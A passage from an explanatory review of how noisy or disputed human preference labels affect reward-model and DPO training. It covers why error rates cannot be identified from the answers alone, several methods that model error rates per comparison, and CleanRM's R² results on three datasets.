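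Preferences add further complications. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which one annotator rates two responses "good" and "normal" and another rates them "good" and "bad". The annotators disagree about the second response but agree that the first is better, so a comparison would record no conflict. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that even trained annotators struggled to decide some pairs with confidence. Reversing the label on such a pair would not make the label more accurate, so *PLC-DPO* treats pairs with no clear preference separately from pairs with the wrong label.

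*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked annotators' mouse movements to record which parts of two responses they read. Such records might help separate careless answers from real differences of opinion, but in this dataset, annotators who read less of a response did not disagree more.

### When the rate differs between questions

If people err more on some comparisons than on others, their answers alone generally do not reveal a separate rate for each comparison. Let p be the probability that people would prefer response A if nobody slipped, and q the share of recorded answers that favour A. Then

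q = η + (1 − 2η)p.

A q of 0.7 could mean that there are no slips and 70% of people prefer A, that η = 0.2 and p = 0.83, or that η = 0.3 and everybody prefers A. More answers give a more precise estimate of q, but they cannot separate η from p.

If the error rate η is the same for every comparison, the learner can measure it on comparisons so obvious that every careful person would give the same answer. This doesn't work if the rate rises with difficulty, because the rate measured on obvious comparisons is then too low for the hard ones.

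Several recent methods assume that a comparison's error rate is related to its content. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) trains a neural network to estimate the probability that each answer is reversed. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns how much weight to give each answer, because the ideal weights depend on quantities the learner doesn't know. An upper bound on the error rate can also be enough for a theoretical guarantee. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) uses such a bound to extend a result from a fixed error rate to one that rises near the boundary between two kinds of example.

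Another solution is to obtain a few reliable answers. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to estimate two error rates for each response, the probability that a good response is marked bad and the probability that a bad one is marked good. A small network outputs these rates, and the learner uses them to convert the noisy labels into estimates of the true ones. The learner compares these estimates with the reliable labels on similar responses and adjusts the rates until they match as closely as possible. It then trains the reward model with a version of the corrected loss that allows for both rates.

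They kept 5% of the labels in three datasets clean and added errors to the rest, at rates that varied between responses. The table gives R², which measures how well the reward model predicted the clean test labels. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse.

| Treatment of errors | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
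| Ignore them | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Assume one rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Discard suspect labels, without using clean ones | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| Estimate rates for each response | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Assuming one error rate worked better than ignoring the errors. Discarding suspect labels, as the earlier paper on optimal transport did, worked better still and used no clean labels. Estimating the rates for each response gave the best results. When Pan and colleagues kept these separate rates but switched to the kind of loss that Christiano and colleagues had used, R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.343 to 0.232.

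The experiments used errors generated by another model and labels for single responses, and the extension to comparisons was left for future work. For a dataset the size of HelpSteer, 5% is about 1,400 labels, which someone would have to check with unusual care. If that person shares the annotators' mistakes, the learner will estimate that the annotators are reliable on the questions they get wrong.
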